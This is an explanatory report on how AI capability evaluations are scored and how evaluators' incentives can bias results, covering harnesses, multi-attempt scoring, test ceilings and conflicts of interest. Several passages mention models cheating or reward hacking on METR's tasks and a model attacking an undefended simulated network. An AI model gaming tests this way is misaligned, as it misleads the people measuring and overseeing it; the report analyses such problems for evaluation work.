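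Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The comparison that spread at Astra's launch set its 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and notes that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but 37 points of the widely quoted gain came from changing the harness.

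### One attempt or the best of several

Pass@10 is one case of best-of-k scoring. For k independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the expected score is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An employer who needs the same job done correctly every time needs to know the chance that all k attempts succeed, rather than the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is p^k. A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts therefore has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right.

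Evaluators should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results, because applying it to the overall average can greatly exaggerate the benefit of extra attempts. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in that last group, its overall average would also be 50%, and the formula would then predict a 99.9% success rate over ten attempts. The correct figure is about 67%, because more attempts don't help on the tasks it never solves.

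An evaluator also has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If a task has n runs and c successes, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in six runs, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Putting the observed rate of one third straight into the simpler formula gives 70%, which is too low on average.

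Readers can sometimes estimate a single-attempt score from a score that allows several attempts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that one of Astra's reported security scores was 99.2% "within four attempts". If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a single-attempt score of about 70% would produce that figure. If some tasks were harder than others, the single-attempt score would have to be higher, so it could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%.

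Best-of-k scoring counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. It measures a model's usefulness to an attacker better than its usefulness to a patient, because an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, while a patient who receives ten different diagnoses may not know which one is right.

### Full credit and partial credit

Evaluators of long tasks must decide how to score work that is mostly right. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sets agents 108 jobs on a simulated computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and emails. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. The jobs have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent can earn credit for each one.

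An agent receives a score from 0 to 1 on each task. Its partial score is the average over all tasks, and its full-credit score is the share of tasks on which it scores exactly 1. The best system in XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but a full-credit score of only 20.6%, so it averaged about 43% on the tasks where it fell short of full credit.

Partial credit distinguishes an agent that missed a final check from one that did nothing, while a pass-or-fail rule gives both zero. But partial credit can also reward work that is of no use, such as a half-finished expense claim. XLANG Lab uses full completion as its main measure, and found that the full-completion rate fell almost to zero on the longest jobs, even where partial scores stayed high.

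The two rules can also give different impressions of progress. An agent that passes each of 27 checkpoints with 95% probability, independently of the others, earns 95% partial credit but completes only 25% of its jobs. If the probability rises to 98%, partial credit goes up by three points while completion more than doubles, to 58%. Real checkpoints are not independent, but the same effect can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

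The choice of scoring rule can even reverse a ranking. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on computer-using models from the Chinese developer Qwen, gives its largest model 21.2% for full completion, narrowly ahead of Opus 4.8, and 53.3% for partial credit, narrowly behind it. The lead on full completion is less than one task out of 108, and Qwen tested its own model, so neither result establishes which system is better.

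Checkpoints also need to be tested for errors. In XLANG Lab's example, a job asks for the shortest walking route, but a scoring program that checks only the waypoints would accept a driving route. Rigid programs can also reject good work over harmless formatting differences. The team looked for both kinds of error by having people redo every job and by reading the attempts of several strong agents.

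METR converts partial scores into passes and failures before it fits its curve. For the AI research problems in RE-Bench, the pass mark in the original study was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A higher pass mark would turn some passes into failures and shorten the estimated time horizon, even if the model's work stayed the same.

### With and without a defender

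The ability to attack a computer network depends on who is defending it, so a success rate measured against an undefended network may be a poor guide to performance against a defended one.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results from a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its score on the same ten attempts is therefore 30% if only full completions count and 69% if every completed step counts.

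The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts for each version, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The test network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. UK AISI concluded that, once given access, the model could on its own attack at least small company systems that were weakly defended and vulnerable. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

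If each of the 32 steps carried a hypothetical 5% chance that a defender would notice and shut the intruder out, an attacker would get through unnoticed only 19% of the time, and a 30% completion rate would fall to about 6%. These runs can't be used to estimate the real detection rate, because alerts had no consequences. If they did, the model might act more quietly or give up sooner.

Developers' thresholds sometimes specify that the target is defended. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5.6, for example, depended on whether the models could attack well-defended targets. Success on an undefended range cannot show that a model has crossed such a threshold, although repeated failure there would be some evidence that it has not. UK AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, partly because undefended ranges were becoming so easy that they could not distinguish between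 the strongest models.

### Fixing the choices in advance

An evaluator that can choose between two harnesses, two success thresholds, three treatments of cheating, and single or best-of-ten scoring has 24 possible figures to report. If it chooses after seeing the results, it may pick the figure it hoped for without meaning to. Pre-specification, or preregistration, means writing these choices down before the runs begin.

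The International Network considers this best practice. In its version, evaluators not only list the settings but also review and approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before setting up access to the model. For a test like those above, a useful plan would specify the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, the main metric, the rule for cheating and whether defenders are present. It would also specify which tasks or runs the evaluator may exclude, and on what grounds.

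Excluding tasks changes the denominator of a score, so exclusions need particular care. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve through practice, reports results on 82 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, the ones that run offline. Suppose an agent completes 20 of those 82, or 24%. Its score on the full set could be from 19% to 43%, depending on how many of the other 26 tasks it completes. The paper discloses the restriction, but a reader who sees only the percentage could still compare it with a score on the full set.

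A plan also has to allow for elicitation, since nobody knows in advance which prompts or tools will suit a new model. An evaluator can adapt the setup to the model on practice tasks, then freeze it before the main runs so that their results can't influence it.

Choosing a rule before testing does not make it a good rule. METR already counted cheating as failure when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule produced a single figure, 11.3 hours, which METR still did not trust. ARC Prize had also chosen its harness before OpenAI's newer models arrived, and OpenAI objected to the choice itself.

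A plan also cannot anticipate every bug or new form of cheating. When something unexpected happens, the evaluator can report both the planned and revised results and explain the change, as METR did in effect by publishing all three of Sol's horizons. If the evaluator keeps the plan private, outsiders cannot tell whether the team followed it or ran several tests and published only one.

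## What a test cannot show above its hardest tasks

Every test has a ceiling, a level above which it cannot tell systems apart. Two pupils with full marks on an arithmetic exam may differ greatly in mathematical ability, but the exam cannot show it. A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the ceiling that the differences between their scores mostly reflect noise or errors in the test.

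A test's ceiling may come from its hardest tasks, from faulty tasks that reject right answers, from a scale that stops at human performance, or from the evaluator's budget. Evaluators need to know which of these limits they have hit, because adding harder tasks won't raise the ceiling if the model is running out of tokens.

### The top of METR's task suite

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) noted that most of the tasks METR used to estimate time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

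The improvement lasted about a month. METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end was again more than five times the estimate. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The Decoder reported METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

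To locate a 50% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. Suppose the five longest tasks in a test each take a person 16 hours, a model solves all five, and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.5. A model with a 16-hour horizon would solve all five only 3% of the time, compared with 23% for a 100-hour horizon and 65% for a 1,000-hour horizon. Solving all five is therefore strong evidence against a horizon of 16 hours, but it does little to distinguish 100 hours from 1,000.

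When a test's hardest tasks are too easy for a model, the test usually underestimates the model's ability. It also hides progress, because a new model cannot score much higher than the last one. A fitted curve can instead produce an overestimate when it extends past the longest task, as it did when METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success. Evaluators can remove the few hardest tasks and recalculate, and a large change means the estimate depended on those tasks.

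Extending the curve upwards also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption within the suite, using results from 26 models, and found that it fails in places. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, while elsewhere difficulty climbs steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again above 16 hours.

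### What five successes establish

The small number of long tasks would matter even without a fitted curve. Let p be the share of all such tasks that a model can solve, and treat the five in the suite as a random sample. The chance that it solves all five is p^5. The lower 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p^5 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Five successes in five tasks therefore establish only that the model can solve more than about 55% of tasks like these, using a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, would start at 48% and so would not rule out a success rate below half. "At least 16 hours" is about the strongest claim that five tasks could support.

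An evaluator needs a much longer unbroken run of successes to establish a higher success rate. Establishing a rate above 80% takes 14 successes out of 14, above 90% takes 29 out of 29, and above 99% takes 299 out of 299.

Repeating the same tasks does not help much. METR runs each task six times, so a perfect record on the five longest would be 30 successes in 30 runs. The same formula would then give a lower limit of about 90%, but that limit would apply only to those five tasks. For other tasks of that length, the limit would still be 55%.

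The corresponding calculation for failure matters more to a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the upper 95% limit on its success rate is the p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After sixty failures in sixty attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 5%. With only ten attempts, the exact limit is 26%. To exclude an attack that works one time in a hundred, a developer needs about 300 attempts, all failures, and even then the limit applies only to the setup that the evaluator used.

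All these limits assume a random sample, which evaluators rarely have. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting its new tasks, and thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although neither the models nor the definition of a time horizon had changed.

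### Tasks that reject right answers

A perfect system fails a task whose answer key is wrong. If 2% of the tasks in a set have wrong answer keys, a system that answers correctly can score at most 98%, so nobody can use the set to show that a system is 99% reliable. Faulty tasks matter most when there are few tasks. If one of METR's five longest tasks were faulty, a perfect system would pass only four of them.

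SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repairs to real software, which OpenAI released in 2024 as a screened version of an older test. A program marks each repair by running tests that the model cannot see. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the set, so a system that always wrote correct code might score no higher than about 84% unless it could guess what the faulty tests required.

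OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test, so near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect more memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

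Epoch had to correct its own FrontierMath test, whose hardest mathematics problems are in Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The correction let Epoch attribute the final scores to the models with more confidence, but the repaired test was useful for measuring the strongest models for only about three months.

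In both cases, the organisation that prepared the test also found its faults. METR also found faults in its own suite. It removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and rewrote the definitions of 40 more, together nearly a third of the suite, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

The usual way to find faulty tasks is to read the ones that strong models keep failing, which is how OpenAI chose the 138 it reviewed. This is efficient, but it finds only faults that lower scores and misses tests that accept wrong answers, because models pass them. Developers also have much less reason to investigate their models' successes than their failures, so an audit needs to include a random sample of passes.

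### People as the top of the scale

Some tests score models against a human baseline and give no extra credit for beating it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness with OpenAI's memory features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. A later model that took 90% fewer actions could score at most a tenth of a point higher. Evaluators can show further improvement by publishing the action counts, which can keep falling after the score has stopped rising.

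Human baselines also limit how hard the tasks can be. METR bases its task lengths mostly on how long people took to complete the tasks, so it has to find people who can do the work and are willing to spend the time. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

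*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates how errors in the human times affect the models' horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

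### When the budget runs out first

A token limit produces a ceiling that looks just like a lack of ability. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget greatly lengthened horizons, so the tests would have shown a ceiling at the smaller budget even if they had included much harder tasks.

The ceiling set by a run's budget is the easiest to detect, because the records show how each run ended. If most failed runs stopped at the limit, the evaluator can rerun some of them with twice the budget and see whether they succeed. If the model submitted a wrong answer with most of its budget unused, the limit did not cause that failure.

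Time limits work in the same way. On 2 November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced GDPx in *GDPx*. It covers 11 fields, from chip design to law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that GDPx gives a model eight hours per task and that Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, cost an average of $51.41 a task. At that price, one attempt at each of the 299 tasks needed to establish 99% reliability would cost about $15,400, much less than writing the tasks and timing people on them.

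### From scores to judgement

When a test saturates, the evaluator can write harder tasks. Opus 5.5 scores only 12% on GDPx, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 5% to saturation in 14 months. Very low scores are also difficult to interpret. According to Tamindir, every model scored zero in law, and a zero alone cannot show whether the tasks are extremely hard or broken. Safety filters also lowered some scores. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, so the test's writers have a commercial interest in the companies it ranks.

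Longer tasks tend to be more open-ended, so someone has to decide what counts as good work, as METR's staff did for the evaluations that models designed. In another task from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

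Unsolved problems have no known upper limit of difficulty and no answer for a model to memorise. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, cites a mathematical problem that stood for 87 years until AI helped settle it. Such a success is strong evidence that a system can do this kind of work, at least with help, but it gives no success rate unless the developer also discloses how many problems the system tried and failed to solve. Experts have to check each solution, and once it is public, later models may learn it in training.

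An uplift trial measures how much faster or better people work with a model, so it does not need a hardest task. METR's first trial with software developers had 16 participants and 246 tasks, and by late 2025 METR was running a larger version with about 40 developers. The evaluator has to decide whom to recruit and which work to include. If a trial lasts months, the company that developed the model may have already replaced it by the time the results are reported.

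Developers have also relied on their own staff's judgement. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated research. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said that Claude could not fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher there, and on that basis decided not to place the model at a higher risk level. The sample was small, and none of the researchers was independent of the company. Surveys can also overstate what a model can do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

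Records of real work are more informative than opinions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Such records cover messy jobs that no benchmark contains, but OpenAI decides what counts as a task and a success, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

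Naam uses these records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR uses times from outside contractors, who take longer than people who know the project. His benchmark-based estimates are also extrapolated from a general capability index. It is plausible that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, and this fits METR's own finding that models do worse on messier tasks, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

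These substitutes are harder for outsiders to check than a score. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's horizons because METR had published its data. For the capability testing in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied on five difficult tasks, which it ran over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers of such an evaluation have to trust the evaluator's choice of tasks and its reading of the results, so they have more reason to ask who chose the evaluator, what it was allowed to see and who could change its report.

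## How an evaluator's stake in the result biases it

An evaluator has a stake in an evaluation if one result would bring it more money, access, standing or job prospects than another. A capability evaluation involves many judgements on which competent people differ, such as when to stop elicitation or whether an attempt counts as cheating. An evaluator with a stake can lean towards the convenient choice in each of these judgements without fabricating any evidence.

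Correcting scoring mistakes can bias a score if the evaluator looks for them only among unwelcome or unexpected results. Suppose a model really solves 40 of 100 tasks, but the scoring program wrongly fails five correct solutions and wrongly passes five incorrect ones. The recorded score is still 40. An evaluator who expected a higher score checks only the failures, rightly changes five to passes, and reports 45. An evaluator who hoped for a lower one checks only the passes, rightly changes five to failures, and reports 35.

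### Where the influence comes from

AI developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Outside evaluators usually get involved because a developer invites or hires them, and either way the developer sets the conditions.

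A developer that picks its evaluator can choose a team known for mild findings, or one whose methods tend to produce the scores the developer wants, so it doesn't have to ask for a favour. Evaluators who want more work then have a reason to become known for leniency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the same incentive among pollution auditors hired by factories.

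Payment gives an evaluator a reason to reach the result the client wants, and a stronger reason when the client provides more of the evaluator's income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many AI evaluators are small enough to depend on a single company's regular contracts. Credit ratings offer some evidence that the amount at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

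An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access to the next model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw on earlier work by Whittaker to argue that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access, even if nobody censors them. Such researchers are likely to soften their criticism or stay silent about whatever the developer would dislike.

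Control over publication changes which results the public sees, even if it doesn't change any measurements. If a developer can block or edit a report, the published findings will tend to favor the developer. An evaluator may also tone down a harsh passage in the first draft if they expect a long argument over it.

An evaluator's staff can have their own stake in the result. Koivula and Tlaie point out that testers who used to work for a developer may own shares that they cannot yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have tested. Both situations give testers a reason to protect the company. Someone who left a developer after a dispute may be biased against it. But excluding former employees would deprive the evaluator of people who know where problems are likely to be.

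### Which way the pressure runs

Developers generally want high scores on the tests that customers read and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score can trigger safeguards or delay a release. Both kinds of test may measure much the same skill, since a model that is good at repairing software is often good at finding ways to attack it. A developer can therefore benefit from reporting results with a large token budget for the first kind of test and a small one for the second. One exception is a company that sells security tools, which benefits when its model looks very good at hacking.

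Outside evaluators and their funders may benefit from alarming findings. According to Koivula and Tlaie, philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap for independent testing. Donors who give because they fear advanced AI may be more willing to renew a grant after a frightening result, and journalists are more likely to report such a result. A government institute may need to justify its budget, although its government may also be trying to attract AI companies. Benchmark makers benefit when leading models do badly on a new test, because people soon lose interest in a test that every model passes.

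Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by ideology as well as industry. Most of the research from other fields concerns people paid to produce a reassuring answer, so it provides less evidence about the strength of pressure to produce an alarming one. The two biases will not necessarily cancel out, since they may differ in size and affect different tests.

### Choosing among honest results

A published result can be biased even if every evaluator is unbiased. Suppose k evaluators estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. If a developer publishes only the highest estimate, its expected bias is

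bias = s × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_k)]

where each Z is a standard normal variable. For k = 3 the expected maximum is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Publishing only the lowest estimate gives a bias of the same size in the other direction.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model succeeds on at least 20% of a set of attack tasks. The model's true success rate is 25%, and s is 5 percentage points.

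| Evaluators | Expected bias if only the most favourable result appears | Chance that at least one reports less than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 82% |

With five evaluators, the lowest estimate averages about 19%, and the developer will probably have an honest report that clears the model. The same arithmetic applies to one evaluator who tries five equally reasonable setups and keeps the most convenient result.

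Evaluators often share errors, for example because they use the same harness. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the selection bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, picking the best of five gives a bias of 0.82s instead of 1.16s. The smaller bias doesn't make the result more trustworthy, because the shared error is still in every estimate.

Publishing all the results removes the selection bias. The average of five independent estimates is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.45s. A reader who sees just the most favourable estimate could correct for the expected bias only if they knew how many evaluators took part.

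A developer can also choose a favourable evaluator before testing starts, if evaluators differ in predictable ways, as forensic psychologists do. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes a study of 558 offenders in Texas scored on the PCL-R, a standard checklist for psychopathy. About 32% of the variation in scores came from differences between the evaluators. If those differences are roughly normal, a lawyer who knew how five evaluators tended to score and hired the most favourable one would shift the expected score by 1.16 × √0.32, or about two-thirds of the overall standard deviation. Scoring more offenders would not average this out, because the same evaluator would lean the same way each time.

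### Loyalty to whoever is paying

Lawyers can choose sympathetic experts, so a gap between the scores of prosecution and defence experts in real trials doesn't prove that being hired by one side changes an expert's judgement. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two explanations by assigning experts to sides rather than letting lawyers choose.

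According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment tools, on condition that they came back three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A lawyer spoke for about 15 minutes to the 108 who returned, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. There was no case, and everyone scored the same three main files. Only four participants guessed the truth.

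On the PCL-R, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, while ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was weaker on the second tool, the Static-99, which requires less judgement. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show how much each side contributed to the gap.

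The experts did not recognise the bias in themselves. After the researchers sent them their scores for comparison, public employees thought private practitioners were at risk of bias, and older experts thought younger ones were.

The gap was wider in real proceedings. Palo Alto University reports that prosecution experts gave an average score of about 24, while defence experts gave the same people about 18. That six-point gap includes any effect of lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. Subtracting the experiment's three-point gap would not isolate this effect, because the cases were different.

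A rigid scoring tool also leaves room for interpretation. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues. The survey suggests that experts report and interpret the same score differently depending on who hired them.

The closest parallels in AI evaluation are grading open-ended work, deciding whether a model cheated and judging how much risk a set of scores implies. METR's staff made such a judgement in deciding which flagged attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were reward hacking. Palo Alto University recommends that psychologists avoid learning who referred a case until they have done the initial scoring. Graders in AI evaluations could similarly score transcripts without knowing which company's model produced them, but the people eliciting the model's capabilities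 usually have to know.

A 15-minute talk with a stranger shifted the experts' scores in the experiment. An AI evaluator may work with the same developer for years, which could strengthen the effect. But unlike those experts, an evaluator that publishes under its own name has a reputation to protect.

### Bias that a check of the methods misses

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how a study's funding relates to its results. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies found the product effective, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

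Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. Yet they were no worse on the standard signs of a badly run trial, such as poor randomisation or missing patients, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment.

The bias therefore has to enter somewhere the usual checklist does not cover. Possible sources listed by the reviewers include the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). For example, a well-run trial could still compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. Companies may also prefer to sponsor products they already expect to work, which could explain part of the gap without bias. Cochrane concluded that there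 was an industry bias, but rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

An AI evaluation could also follow its plan exactly, with plenty of runs and careful statistics, and still address a question that suits the developer. A test of whether a model can attack a network entirely by itself may be sound but provide little evidence of how much the model would help a skilled attacker. Medical reviewers can detect this kind of pattern because they have many comparable trials. AI has far fewer comparable evaluations, and each model is soon out of date.

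### Changing who chooses and who pays

Duflo and colleagues tested whether different incentives would make auditors more truthful. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. The rules already contained safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports.

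But the factories still chose and paid the auditors. The factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes together:

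- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, including 73% just below it. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of factories were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory had complied. The four changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Factories under the new system also polluted less.

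The researchers could not tell how much each change contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The reforms did not end false reporting. Auditors still put 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured them.

The Gujarat results are the strongest evidence that an evaluator's incentives affect its findings and that reform can help. They are weaker evidence about unintentional bias, because many of the auditors seem to have made up their numbers. Random assignment needs a pool of competent evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, but few organisations have the staff, security and access to test a leading AI model.

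### Declaring an interest

Disclosure is easier than changing who pays, because the evaluator only has to state its interest and leave readers to allow for it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

Students estimated the value of coins in six jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and received a suggested value from an adviser who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. In one group, estimators saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion saying that the adviser gained from a high estimate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, according to Cain's dissertation.

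| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice they received, a change that was not statistically significant. Their average estimate was close to the truth because the inflated advice offset a general tendency to guess too low, but their individual errors grew. A second experiment avoided this complication by using house prices, which people judged more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed one $255,000.

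Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, or they may exaggerate because they expect the other person to give their advice less weight.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have reputations to protect or their clients can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew the narrow range containing the answer and often gave figures outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection matters because most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Disclosure laws in medicine have also had mixed effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that one in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds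 of drug, while a 2012 federal law hardly changed companies' average payments to prescribers and led to larger payments to fewer doctors.

Readers of an AI evaluation are in much the same position as the estimators. They may learn that the developer paid the evaluator or supplied its tokens, but not whether to adjust a score by one percentage point or twenty. Evaluators that publish regularly have reputations, which should help, but a reputation for accuracy depends on people eventually finding out who was right.

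### Checking an estimate without a known answer

The Gujarat researchers could send someone to measure the same chimney again, and the coin jars had a known value. Few capability estimates can be checked this way, because nobody knows the best result a model could achieve across all the setups available to a user.

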